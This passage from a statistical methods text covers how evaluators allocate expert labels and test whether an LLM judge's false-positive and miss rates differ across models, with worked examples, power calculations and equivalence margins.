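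Old labels can also help plan the first round. Lotspeich and colleagues were planning an audit of 500 tuberculosis patients in five countries and had an earlier audit of only 40. Relying fully on the earlier audit would have meant assigning 279 labels to a country with 932 records and 56 to one with 2,380, although it had checked only seven patients in the first country and six in the second. They chose to use the old estimates for only the first 250 labels, then re-estimate everything before allocating the rest. An evaluator who has labels from a previous version of a model could use them in the same way.

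### A two-round plan with 400 labels

Models A and B from the first section have true failure rates of 5% and 1%, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator divides the first 200 labels equally among the four groups, and we suppose the experts find the numbers of failures below.

| Group | Outputs | Round 1 labels | Failures found | Smoothed failure share | Round 2 labels, for difference | Round 2 labels, for odds ratio |
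|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 875 | 50 | 23 | 46.1% | 2 | 0 |
| A, unflagged | 9,125 | 50 | 1 | 2.9% | 136 | 45 |
| B, flagged | 575 | 50 | 7 | 14.7% | 0 | 0 |
| B, unflagged | 9,425 | 50 | 0 | 1.0% | 62 | 155 |

The smoothed share is (failures + 0.5) / (labels + 1), which keeps the estimate for the last group above zero. With these shares, the estimated failure rates are 6.7% for A and 1.8% for B.

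To estimate the difference between the failure rates, the evaluator multiplies each group's size by its estimated standard deviation, which gives 436, 1,542, 204 and 929. Dividing all 400 labels in those proportions gives targets of about 56, 198, 26 and 119. Yang and colleagues apply the same rule in each round. They set each group's target for all labels through that round, then subtract the labels already taken.

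B's flagged outputs already have 50 labels, nearly twice their target. The evaluator can't undo those labels, so they leave that group at 50 and divide the other 350 among the remaining three groups, which brings their totals to 52, 186 and 112. Each of these three groups already has 50 labels from the first round, so the second round adds 2, 136 and 62.

If the true rates had been known, the best totals would have been 86, 188, 39 and 86. The two-round plan's variance is 8% above that optimum, compared with 30% for a plan with 100 labels in each group. Balancing on the flag alone would do about as well as balancing on model and flag together, since both models have the same number of outputs. A random sample of 400, weighted by flag afterwards, would have about twice the optimal variance.

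Just over half the time, the first round's 50 unflagged outputs from each model would contain no missed failures. The second round would then give A's unflagged outputs too few labels, and the variance would be 12% above the optimum, though still well below the variance under joint balance.

For the odds ratio, 155 of the second 200 labels go to B's unflagged outputs, because errors in estimating the smaller failure rate affect the ratio more. An evaluator who wants both quantities can minimise a weighted sum of their variances, after putting them on a common scale. Yang and colleagues tested such weights on two regression coefficients. When one coefficient had three times the weight of the other, the estimate of the less-weighted one was only slightly less precise. Its precision fell most when it had no weight.

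### When the first round finds no missed failures

Without smoothing, the estimated variance for B's unflagged outputs would be zero, as with a small pilot that contains no failures, and this group would get no more labels even though it holds 94% of B's outputs. The judge missed 20 of B's 100 failures, but 50 random unflagged outputs contain none of those 20 about 90% of the time. Fifty labels without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 6% among the unflagged outputs. At 6%, the judge would have missed more than 500 failures, compared with the 80 it caught.

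For the odds ratio, planning with a zero variance would roughly double the true variance compared with the smoothed plan. For the difference, it would do little harm to the allocation in this example, because A's unflagged outputs need most of the labels anyway. But the reported standard error would be too small, because it would omit the variance from B's unflagged outputs, which is about a third of the total.

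Using some smoothing matters much more than the exact amount. Adding one failure and one non-failure to each group's counts, instead of half of each, moves about 15 of the 400 labels to B's unflagged outputs and raises the variance by about 3%. Yang and colleagues suggest similar regularised estimates for small groups, as well as a larger first round or fewer rounds. Setting a minimum number of labels per group does not solve the problem by itself. Lotspeich and colleagues' minimum of 10 would change nothing here, because B's unflagged outputs already have 50 labels.

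Lotspeich and colleagues suggest that when the search fails because error rates are extremely low, researchers might treat the recorded variable as error-free. This would be a mistake for a judge when failures are rare, because a sample of 50 can't distinguish a judge that misses no failures from one that misses a fifth of them.

### Keeping track of selection probabilities

After both rounds, outputs in different groups have had very different chances of selection, and the second-round chances depended on the first round's results. The simplest analysis pools the rounds within each group and bases the inverse-probability weights on the total number of labels. After the first round, each label on A's unflagged outputs represented 9,125 / 50, or about 183 outputs. After the second, each represents 9,125 / 186, or about 49. The evaluator has to recalculate the weights for the first-round labels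 too, because keeping their old weights and giving the new labels separate weights would count most outputs twice.

Suppose the second round finds one failure among the two flagged outputs from A, one more missed failure from A and none from B. The failure rates are then

$$\hat\pi_A = 0.0875 \times \frac{24}{52} + 0.9125 \times \frac{2}{186} = 5.0\%$$

$$\hat\pi_B = 0.0575 \times \frac{7}{50} + 0.9425 \times \frac{0}{112} = 0.8\%$$

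The estimated difference is 4.2 points, and the true difference is 4. The estimates use the actual counts, but the standard error should keep the smoothing for B's unflagged outputs, which makes the standard error about 1.1 points.

Lotspeich and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which needs no weights. They mark a record as validated if auditors checked it in either round, and fit one model to all the records, checked or not. The selection probabilities drop out of the calculation because they depend only on data the researchers have already seen. This would no longer hold if experts skipped outputs they found hard to judge, or if auditors couldn't find some charts, because whether a label is missing might then depend on the true outcome.

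Pooling the rounds introduces a small bias because the first round's results determine how many more labels a group gets. If a group shows no failures at first and then gets no more labels, its estimate stays at zero. A group that shows one failure gets many more labels, which pull its high estimate down. Low estimates therefore persist more often than high ones. With A's first-round results as in the table and a true missed-failure share of 0.21% for B, a plan for the difference without smoothing would estimate B's share at 0.08% on average. With smoothing, the average is 0.19%. An evaluator can remove nearly all of the remaining bias by estimating each group's failure share separately in each round and averaging the two estimates with weights fixed in advance. This requires some second-round labels in every group and usually reduces precision somewhat.

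Any analysis that relies on weights also requires every output to have some chance of selection. Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues (2025) relaxed this rule in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, where they checked the charts of 100 out of 1,000 patients in three rounds. Based on simulations that used their early results, they targeted the patients whose use of hospital care was hardest to predict. That design gives predictable patients no chance of selection. Weighting can't correct for this, so the results depend on a statistical model. Similarly, if experts saw only a judge's most surprising verdicts, the estimated error rate on all the others would depend on the model's assumptions.

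## Testing whether error rates are equal

With expert labels on outputs from every model, an evaluator can test whether the judge errs equally often on each model. Crayton's audit of an automatic scorer is a useful example because it includes full counts for every group. Its groups are six prompt conditions, and its reference labels come from another language model, Mistral Large 3, but the same tests apply when the groups are models and the labels come from experts.

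### The counts from 288 responses

A failure in this audit is a response with an unsupported claim about an invented film, city or scientist. Crayton took 48 responses from each condition, eight from each of six language models, and compared the scorer's verdicts with the reference labels:

| Prompt condition | Failures caught | Acceptable responses flagged | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
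| Spontaneous | 27 of 27 | 7 of 21 | 33.3% (17.2–54.6%) |
| Soft cue | 7 of 10 | 1 of 38 | 2.6% (0.5–13.5%) |
| Neutral | 23 of 23 | 1 of 25 | 4.0% (0.7–19.5%) |
| Existence | 15 of 16 | 3 of 32 | 9.4% (3.2–24.2%) |
| Confidence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 28 | 17.9% (7.9–35.6%) |
| Authority | 28 of 28 | 1 of 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6%) |

The false-positive rate (one minus specificity) ranges from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions. Overall, the scorer flagged 18 of the 164 acceptable responses, or 11%. If its true rate were 11% in every condition, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 15 points on average because there are so few responses, but the actual gap is 31 points.

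### Fisher's exact test

Take the two extreme conditions, spontaneous and soft cue. Together they have 59 acceptable responses, and the scorer flagged eight. If it were equally likely to flag an acceptable response in either condition, those eight would be a random draw from the 59. The probability that seven or more of them fall among the 21 spontaneous responses is

$$\frac{\binom{21}{7}\binom{38}{1}+\binom{21}{8}}{\binom{59}{8}} = 0.002$$

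The two-sided Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one, in either direction. The most extreme split in the opposite direction, with no spontaneous responses among the eight, has a probability of 2.2%. Because this split is more likely than the observed one, it isn't included, and the two-sided p-value is also 0.002.

The test is exact for small counts, but it treats all the responses as independent. It also compares the columns of the four-cell table directly, which is valid only if the labelled responses are a random sample from each group, so a sample stratified by flag needs a different test.

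### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test can compare all six conditions at once. It fits the counts twice, with one false-positive rate of 11% for everyone and then with a separate rate for each condition, and measures how much better the separate rates fit. With $O$ for an observed count and $E$ for the count expected under the common rate, the statistic is

$$G = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

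summed over the flagged and unflagged acceptable responses in all six conditions. For these data $G$ is 15.0. Separate rates will always fit at least as well as a common one, so the question is whether 15.0 is more than chance would produce with five extra rates. The usual reference is a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.010. The approximation is rough here because the common rate implies only two to four false positives per condition.

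Evaluators can also use the fits to choose between common and separate rates. *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) does this with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a two-point penalty for each extra rate. In the scorer's case, separate rates would add 10 points in penalties but improve the fit by 15, so the criterion favours them.

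Their example shows how the wrong choice can bias a result. They studied the association between two vaginal infections in 916 women who had all taken both a cheap and an accurate test for each infection. The cheap tests gave an odds ratio that was nearly 50% too high. They then tried to correct it using the accurate results for only a quarter of the women. The correction barely changed the odds ratio when they assumed that each test's error rates were the same for everyone, but brought it close to the answer from the accurate tests when they let the errors on each infection depend on the other infection.

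### The regression clustered by question

Crayton used a third test, which doesn't reject equal false-positive rates. The 164 acceptable responses came from only 102 questions, so some responses share a question. An odd film title may confuse the scorer in several responses, and those mistakes provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

A linear regression estimates how the false-positive rate differs between prompt conditions, adjusted for the model that wrote each response. The outcome is 1 if the scorer flagged an acceptable response and 0 if it didn't. Because questions repeat, the standard errors are clustered by question, which allows for responses to the same question having correlated errors. The test of whether all six conditions have the same false-positive rate gives a statistic of 9.10 and a p-value of 0.105. For the extreme pair of conditions, the adjusted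 difference is 32.5 percentage points, and the p-value is 0.157 after correction for 15 comparisons.

The next table compares these results with those of the other tests. The third row shows results from a regression-style test that treats all responses as independent and does not account for which model wrote them.

| Test of false-positive rates | p, all six conditions | p, extreme pair | p, extreme pair, corrected for 15 comparisons |
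|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact | – | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Difference in rates, no clustering | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Regression clustered by question | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.157 |

Clustering therefore explains only part of the difference between the tests' results. Fisher's test and the likelihood-ratio test calculate what would happen if the rates were equal. The regression estimates the variance from each condition's own results, and 7 flags out of 21 imply a much larger variance than the common rate of 11% does. This difference in variance alone raises the p-value for all six conditions from 0.010 to 0.033. The rest of the increase comes from clustering, the adjustment for models and a small-sample correction, which together raise the variance of the difference for the extreme pair by roughly 40%.

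Clustering from repeated questions within one condition adds uncertainty to the estimated difference in error rates. Clustering can reduce that uncertainty when the same question appears in both conditions, because the question's difficulty partly cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

The clustered test is the safer of the two when questions repeat. But three of the six conditions have only one false positive each, so in each of those conditions a single response largely determines the estimated variance of the false-positive rate. The counts suggest that the scorer's false-positive rate depends on the prompt, but they are too small to establish it.

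Crayton's tests cover only false positives. The scorer missed four failures, three of them in the soft-cue condition, which had 10 of the 124 failures. If every failure were equally likely to be missed, the probability that three or more of the four misses would be in that condition is about 0.15%, or 0.9% after allowing for the six conditions in which this could have happened. This calculation also assumes that misses are independent, and one awkward question could account for several of them. Still, the evidence for unequal sensitivity is at least as strong as the evidence for unequal specificity.

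### What choosing the pair afterwards does

If a scorer's error rates were the same in all six conditions and an evaluator tested each of the 15 pairs of conditions at the 5% level, at least one pair would show a significant difference about 37% of the time, assuming large groups of equal size. An evaluator who looks at the results and tests only the pair that differs most has in effect run all 15 tests, since any pair could have been the one chosen.

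Holm's correction accounts for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. The extreme pair's p-value is the smallest, so it is multiplied by 15, which raises it from 0.010 to 0.157 in the clustered analysis. If Crayton had named that pair before seeing the data, it would have needed no correction, and the same responses would have supported a difference.

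The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 10 pairs for five models to 55 for eleven. An evaluator who cares only about comparisons with a baseline can say so in advance and correct for just four tests with five models, or 10 with eleven.

Choosing the extreme pair also exaggerates the difference, because the highest observed rate is probably above its true value and the lowest is probably below. This matters when choosing a sample size. Crayton estimates that about 20 acceptable responses per condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as the observed extreme, while detecting a 10-point difference between rates of about 20% and 30% would require 292 per condition. These figures match a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single planned comparison of independent responses. Correcting for 15 comparisons raises them to about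 35 and 530.

The figure of 20 is too low for a new study. The audit already had 21 and 38 acceptable responses in the two extreme conditions, and the corrected clustered test did not detect a difference. The figure of 292 is more useful, but it includes only acceptable responses. These made up 57% of the audit, so an evaluator would need to label about 510 responses per condition to get 292 acceptable ones.

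### When every model answers the same prompts

Evaluators can often avoid the problem of repeated questions by giving every AI model the same prompts and comparing the judge's errors within each prompt. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) did this with 35 coding agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three language models judged whether each fix worked, and software tests supplied the reference labels.

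For each bug, Li shuffled the judge's verdicts on the failed fixes among the agents that wrote those fixes, then did the same for the successful fixes. If the judge treats the agents alike, shuffling should make no systematic difference. Repeating this 9,999 times shows how much the agents' acceptance rates vary by chance. For all three judges, the actual rates varied more than in any shuffle, which gives a p-value of 0.0001. GPT-6 Sol, for example, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent.

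This permutation test accounts for differences in difficulty between bugs because it compares agents only on the same bug. It also tests a different claim from Fisher's test. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious failures and 50% of subtle ones, whichever model produced them. If 80% of one model's failures are obvious and only 20% of another's are, the judge's sensitivity is 82% for the first model and 58% for the second. Fisher's test would detect this difference with a large enough sample, while a test within prompts would correctly find that the judge treats the two models alike. Correcting a model's flag rate requires the judge's overall sensitivity for that model, so equal treatment within prompts isn't enough. The overall rates can also be equal even though the judge treats the models differently, if the errors that depend on the model cancel out.

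For two models, McNemar's test makes the same within-prompt comparison. Among the prompts on which both models failed, the evaluator counts how often the judge caught only the first model's failure and how often it caught only the second's. If the judge treats the models equally, the two counts should differ only by chance. Prompts where the judge caught both failures or neither don't affect the result, so the test needs many shared failures, which are scarce when both models rarely fail.

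Testing many judges creates a multiple-comparison problem. Li also ran a permutation test on 15 automatic evaluators of web-browsing agents, using expert labels on 1,106 attempts. The test rejected equal error rates for nine evaluators before Holm's correction and five after.

A single planned test for a trend can be more informative than many pairwise tests. Li saw that evaluators of web-browsing agents accepted failures more often when the agent was more capable, and predicted the same pattern for coding before reading those verdicts. The prediction held, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and the judge's tendency to accept its failures, compared with other agents' failures on the same bugs. Judges accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the other half. A judge may therefore be least sensitive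 to failures by the models that look safest, although the reference labels here came from software tests, which are also sometimes wrong.

### Testing a flag-stratified sample

The raw counts in a flag-stratified sample depend on how the evaluator split the labels, so the test has to compare weighted estimates. It can use the log odds of sensitivity, as the formulas for the best split did. With $x_1$ failures among $n_1$ flagged labels and $x_0$ among $n_0$ unflagged labels, the log odds and their variance are

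$$L = \ln\frac{f\,x_1/n_1}{(1-f)\,x_0/n_0}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_0}-\frac{1}{n_0}$$

where $f$ is the flag rate and $V$ is the variance from Arifin and Yusof used earlier, rewritten in counts. For two models, C and D, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{L_C - L_D}{\sqrt{V_C + V_D}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal sensitivity at the 5% level. Suppose each model has 10,000 outputs and the experts find the following:

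| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged by the judge | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Failures among 100 flagged labels | 70 | 60 |
| Failures among 200 unflagged labels | 10 | 20 |
| Sensitivity, unweighted | 88% | 75% |
| Sensitivity, weighted | 78% | 51% |
| Log odds of weighted sensitivity | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Variance of log odds | 0.099 | 0.052 |

The difference in log odds is 1.20 with a standard error of 0.39, so $z$ is 3.1 and the p-value is 0.002. Fisher's test on the unweighted counts (70 of 80 against 60 of 80) gives a p-value of about 0.07 and would miss the difference.

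Unweighted counts can also produce a difference that doesn't exist. In the first section's example, the judge has a specificity of 95% on both A and B. If experts label 150 flagged and 150 unflagged outputs from each, the expected counts give unweighted specificities of 65% and 54%, and an ordinary test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. More labels in the same proportions would make this false result look even more certain. The weighted specificities from the same counts are both 95%. (To test specificity, the evaluator uses the log odds of specificity and counts acceptable outputs instead of failures in the variance.)

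The test for sensitivity fails when the experts find no missed failures, because the log odds are then infinite. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact bound for this case. It validates an algorithm that searches medical records for breast cancer recurrence, using reviewers who read the charts of all the patients it flagged and a random sample of the rest. The bound is the largest number of missed cases that is still plausible when the sample contains none. If experts read all of B's flagged outputs and found 80 failures, then found none in 150 of its 9,425 unflagged outputs, as many as 227 missed failures would still be plausible. The judge's sensitivity on B could then be anywhere from 26% to 100%, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison with its sensitivity on A.

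Sensitivity is also hard to estimate when a sample contains few missed failures. In document search, sensitivity is called recall, and researchers estimate it from separate samples of retrieved and unretrieved documents. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example with a true recall of 25%, where samples of 100 documents from each set produce an average estimate of 31%. The estimates are also so skewed that a normal distribution describes them poorly. Webber recommends simulating plausible numbers of relevant documents in each set, given the sample, and calculating recall from each simulated pair. An evaluator could do this for two models and look at the distribution of the difference in sensitivity, even when one sample contains no missed failures.

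### Why a test of flag precision won't do

Flag precision depends on the models' failure rates, as the first section showed, so comparing it between models doesn't test whether the judge's error rates are equal. If 46 of 100 flags were correct for A and 14 of 100 for B, the p-value would be below 0.00001, even though the judge has the same error rates on both models.

The scorer's data show the opposite mistake, where a test of precision misses a difference in false-positive rates. The scorer's false-positive rate was 33.3% in the spontaneous condition and 2.6% in the soft-cue condition (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.002). Its precision was 27 of 34 and 7 of 8 (p = 1.0). The spontaneous condition had nearly three times as many failures, which kept precision high despite the extra false positives. Across all six conditions, a likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.16 for precision and p = 0.010 for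 false-positive rates.

Precision also depends on which outputs the evaluator samples. In the neutral condition, precision was 96% in the balanced audit but 67% in a separate audit that Crayton enriched with difficult cases.

### Testing the reported difference directly

An evaluator may care less about the error rates than about whether scoring errors have distorted the difference between two groups. The 7.0-point overstatement mentioned in the first section comes from a test of this kind. Crayton used 300 matched cases, each consisting of one model and one question under several follow-up prompts. The reference rater labelled every response. For a prompt that expressed certainty and a neutral one, the distortion in case $i$ is

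$$d_i = (s_{i,\text{certainty}} - s_{i,\text{neutral}}) - (r_{i,\text{certainty}} - r_{i,\text{neutral}})$$

where $s$ is the scorer's verdict, $r$ is the reference label, and 1 means a failure. The average of $d_i$ is the difference between the two signed errors. It includes false positives and false negatives in the proportions in which they occur, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

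The scorer found 28 more failures under the certainty prompt than under the neutral one, and the reference rater found seven more. The remaining 21, out of 300 cases, make up the 7.0 points. To get the interval, Crayton resampled the 112 questions 2,000 times, keeping all the responses to each question together. The results for three comparisons, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Scorer | Reference rater | Scorer minus reference (95% interval) |
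|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty against neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confidence against neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence against an instruction to assume existence and answer directly | −16.3 | −16.7 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

The 288-response audit also included the confidence and neutral conditions. Fisher's test of their false-positive rates (5 of 28 against 1 of 25) gives a p-value of 0.20. The matched sample detected a distortion between the same two conditions, partly because it had 300 responses per condition, while the audit had 48. Matching also helps when a difficult question misleads the scorer under both prompts, because the two errors cancel.

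The evidence for the 7.0-point distortion is moderate. Its interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, which becomes about 0.05 after Holm's correction for three comparisons. The true difference is also 2.3 points with a second reference rater, MiniMax M3, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two raters is right. The distortion in the second row is less certain, because with MiniMax M3 the difference between the confidence and neutral prompts is 10.7 points, almost the same as the scorer's 11.3. Expert labels would be needed to decide between the raters.

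The matched audit took 2,400 ratings because two raters labelled four responses in each case. An evaluator comparing two models on 300 matched prompts would need 600 expert labels.

A judge's scores alone cannot show whether its error rates are equal across models, however large the sample. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on uncorrected scores produced too many false positives under several kinds of judge bias. Tests that corrected the scores with human labels kept the false-positive rate near 5%.

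### Equal errors can distort a difference, and unequal ones can cancel

A test of equal error rates and a test of the reported difference can give different results and both be correct. In the first section's example, the judge's error rates were the same for A and B, but its errors shrank the difference between them from 4 points to 3. With a large enough sample, a paired test would detect this 1-point distortion, while a test of equal error rates would find no difference in the rates.

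Suppose the judge's specificity on B is 96% instead of 95%. It flags 8.75% of A's outputs, as before, and 4.76% of B's. The difference is 3.99 points, almost exactly the true difference of 4. The judge's error rates now differ between the models, but the lower false-alarm rate on B offsets the shrinkage that equal error rates cause.

Li found partial cancellation of this kind in comparisons between older and newer versions of coding agents. Across 60 combinations of judge and version pair, unequal errors inflated the newer version's estimated improvement by 6.8 points on average (95% interval 5.8 to 7.7). The usual shrinkage reduced the estimate by about 4 points, so the judges overstated the improvement by only 2.8 points (1.6 to 4.2). An evaluator can't count on this cancellation for a particular pair. After one change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on the software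 tests fell by 0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4 for the change), while two of the judges reported improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Cancellation also helps only if the evaluator reports the raw difference. In the example with 96% specificity on B, the paired test would show almost no distortion, but correcting both models with A's error rates would give B an impossible failure rate of (0.0476 − 0.05) / 0.75, or −0.3%.

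## How many labels the test needs when failures are rare

An algorithm that searches medical records for a rare disease is as hard to validate as a judge that looks for rare failures. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 charts contains about ten cases. If the algorithm finds nine of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 99.5%. (The plain version of the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 98%.) If its specificity on the other 490 charts is also 90%, the 95% interval for specificity is narrower, from 87% to 92.5%.

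A test of equal sensitivity needs an estimate like the first one for each model, so it inherits the uncertainty of both.

### Failures needed to detect a difference

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually plan for 80%. To compare sensitivities $Se_1$ and $Se_2$ at the 5% level, the number of true failures needed from each model is approximately

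$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\,\overline{Se}\,(1-\overline{Se})} + 0.84\sqrt{Se_1(1-Se_1)+Se_2(1-Se_2)}\right]^2}{(Se_1-Se_2)^2}$$

where $\overline{Se}$ is the average of the two. For sensitivities of 90% and 70%, this gives 62 failures per model. Experts who read random outputs have to read $n/\pi$ of them to find that many, where $\pi$ is the failure rate:

| True sensitivities | Failures per model | Random labels per model, 5% failure rate | Random labels per model, 1% failure rate |
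|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 3,980 | 19,900 |

These figures are low estimates. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 72 failures per model in the second row. The label counts are averages, so an evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of finding 62 failures at a 1% failure rate should plan for about 7,600 labels. With five models and a correction for all ten pairs, the requirement rises to about 105 failures per model.

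Medical researchers arrive at similar numbers for a single test. *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* (Holtman, Berger and colleagues) describes a bowel disease that affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with lasting stomach complaints. A study of 6,146 such children would include 61 cases. If the test found 49 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, give or take 10 percentage points.

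With a typical budget of 300 random labels per model, experts in the running example find about 15 failures from A, which fails 5% of the time, and three from B, which fails 1% of the time. If the judge's true sensitivity is 90% on A and 70% on B, Fisher's test on 15 and three failures detects the difference about 7% of the time. This happens only if the judge misses at least two of B's three failures. If it misses exactly two, it must also catch all 15 of A's.

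More labels on A would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from B. If the judge is about equally sensitive on both models, the best division for this test gives each model labels in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 2.2 times as many to B as to A. A budget planned for estimating the difference between the failure rates gives A more labels, so it is poorly divided for checking the judge.

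Comparing specificity takes far fewer labels. Distinguishing a specificity of 90% from one of 70% takes the same 62 outputs per model, but these are acceptable outputs, so 63 random labels per model are enough at a 1% failure rate. A smaller gap, such as 95% against 90%, takes about 440 random labels per model.

The test needs even fewer labels if experts label flagged outputs. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the flag rate, which the evaluator knows exactly, is close to the false-positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 5.75% of one model's outputs and 10.7% of another's, and both models fail 1% of the time. If experts read 30 flagged outputs from each model and find about the expected number of failures, the estimated false-positive rates are roughly 4–6% and 9–11%. These 60 labels are then enough to show that the judge's specificity differs between the models.

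### Why more flagged labels barely help

Bhasin and colleagues suggest sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients to make up for the shortage of cases. In their example of 500 charts, an even split would raise the expected number of cases from 10 to about 39, but nearly all of the extra cases are ones the algorithm found. The 250 unflagged charts would contain 0.6 missed cases on average, compared with one in a random sample of 500. With an even split, the evaluator would need about 64% more charts to estimate sensitivity as precisely as a random sample weighted by flag does.

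A second example in the same paper shows how much the sensitivity estimate depends on the missed cases. Reviewers read 50 of 100 flagged charts and 50 of 1,000 unflagged ones, and found 49 cases among the flagged charts and three among the unflagged. Weighting lowers the estimated sensitivity from 94% to 62%. Bhasin and colleagues give the corrected figure an interval of 55% to 68%, which is too narrow for an estimate based on only three missed cases. The log-odds variance used earlier for splitting labels gives an interval of about 35% to 83%.

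The same formula shows how many labels the best split can save. The next table assumes a model with a 1% failure rate and a judge whose flags are right 60% of the time. It gives the number of labels needed to estimate the log odds of sensitivity with a fixed precision, scaled so that a random sample that ignores the known flag rate needs 100.

| Sample | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|
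| Random, flag rate ignored | 100 | 100 |
| Random, weighted by flag | 94 | 82 |
| Best split | 93 | 75 |
| Even split | 177 | 138 |

The best split between flagged and unflagged outputs saves 7% of the labels when sensitivity is 90% and 25% when it is 70%. Most of that saving comes from weighting by the flag rate, which doesn't change which outputs the experts read. Choosing the split saves only a further 1% at 90% sensitivity and 8% at 70%. At 90% sensitivity, the best design takes only 2.5% of its labels from the flagged outputs, because the failures that are hardest to find are among the unflagged ones, where about one output in a thousand is a failure.

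For a test of 90% against 70%, the best split would reduce the labels needed per model from 6,200 to between 5,000 and 5,500. Irwig and colleagues found that the savings are larger for a judge that misses most failures, like the unclear-format scanner that Mohl and colleagues tested. With a judge that poor, the missed failures are probably a more urgent problem than whether the judge's errors differ between models.

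### Showing that two sensitivities are equal

A test that finds no difference may have too few failures to detect one. If the judge catches nine of one model's ten failures and seven of another's, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.58, although the observed gap is 20 percentage points. With 62 failures per model, if the judge catches 80% of each model's failures, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −14 to +14 points.

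To show that two sensitivities are equal for practical purposes, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and rule out any larger difference. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the first sensitivity is too high and one against the possibility that it is too low. The evaluator declares equivalence if both tests reject at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For two sensitivities that are both 80%, the failures needed from each model for an 80% chance of success are

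$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{\text{margin}^2}$$

Showing that the judge's sensitivities on two models lie within 20 points of each other takes about 69 failures per model. A margin of 10 points takes about 274, and a margin of 5 points about 1,100. At a 1% failure rate, finding 1,100 failures takes about 110,000 random labels per model. These figures assume that the judge is equally sensitive on both models. If the true sensitivities differ by two points, showing that they lie within five takes about 2,200 failures per model.

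Model B's 10,000 outputs contain only 100 failures, so the evaluator could not meet the five-point margin without generating about 100,000 more. (Experts who labelled all 10,000 would know exactly how many of those 100 failures the judge caught, but by then nobody would need the judge.)

A margin of five points is also stricter than many comparisons require. The number of caught failures is proportional to sensitivity, so if the judge catches 80% of one model's failures and 75% of the other's, the ratio of caught failures is off by about 6%. That error is unimportant when the models' failure rates differ by a factor of five, but it is most of the difference when they differ by a tenth, so assuming equal sensitivity is riskiest in close comparisons. Specificity needs a much tighter margin when failures are rare, but it is also the quantity that labels can estimate precisely.

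### When a model has no confirmed failures

The core sample that Zhang and Coston labelled for five models contained only three inaccurate explanations, so at least two of the models had none in the sample. The judge's sensitivity on those models can't be estimated from this sample, because it would be zero divided by zero.

No statistical method can fill that gap from the labels alone. Fisher's test always gives a p-value of 1 when one model has no failures, whatever the judge did on the others. If the judge and the expert agree on all 21 responses from such a model, the agreement rate can look reassuring, but it measures only specificity because all 21 responses are acceptable. Cohen's kappa is a better warning in this case. It was 0.000 for the five models together, despite 97% agreement, because a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert no more often than chance would predict.

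When failures are rare, adding labels improves the test slowly. At a 1% failure rate, an evaluator needs to label about 300 random outputs to be 95% sure of finding at least one failure, and about 1,570 to be 95% sure of finding at least ten. Ten failures give an interval like the one in Bhasin and colleagues' first example.

Setting a lower limit on sensitivity takes fewer expert labels than estimating it, but still takes many. Suppose experts have read all of B's flagged outputs and confirmed 80 failures. They then read 1,000 unflagged outputs and find two more, which is about the number to expect. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with as many as 59 missed failures among all 9,425 unflagged outputs, so the judge's sensitivity on B is at least 57%.

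### Finer strata from scores or a second judge

If the missed failures are scattered among many unflagged outputs, the evaluator can look for a smaller group that contains most of them. Many judges give a score as well as a verdict, and the unflagged outputs with the highest scores may include more failures than the rest. A second judge can also flag outputs that the first one passed. The evaluator then samples at random within each group and weights each group by its size.

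Choi and colleagues form such groups from a model's reported confidence. As with the bands of judge scores described earlier, grouping by an uninformative score wastes effort but doesn't bias the result.

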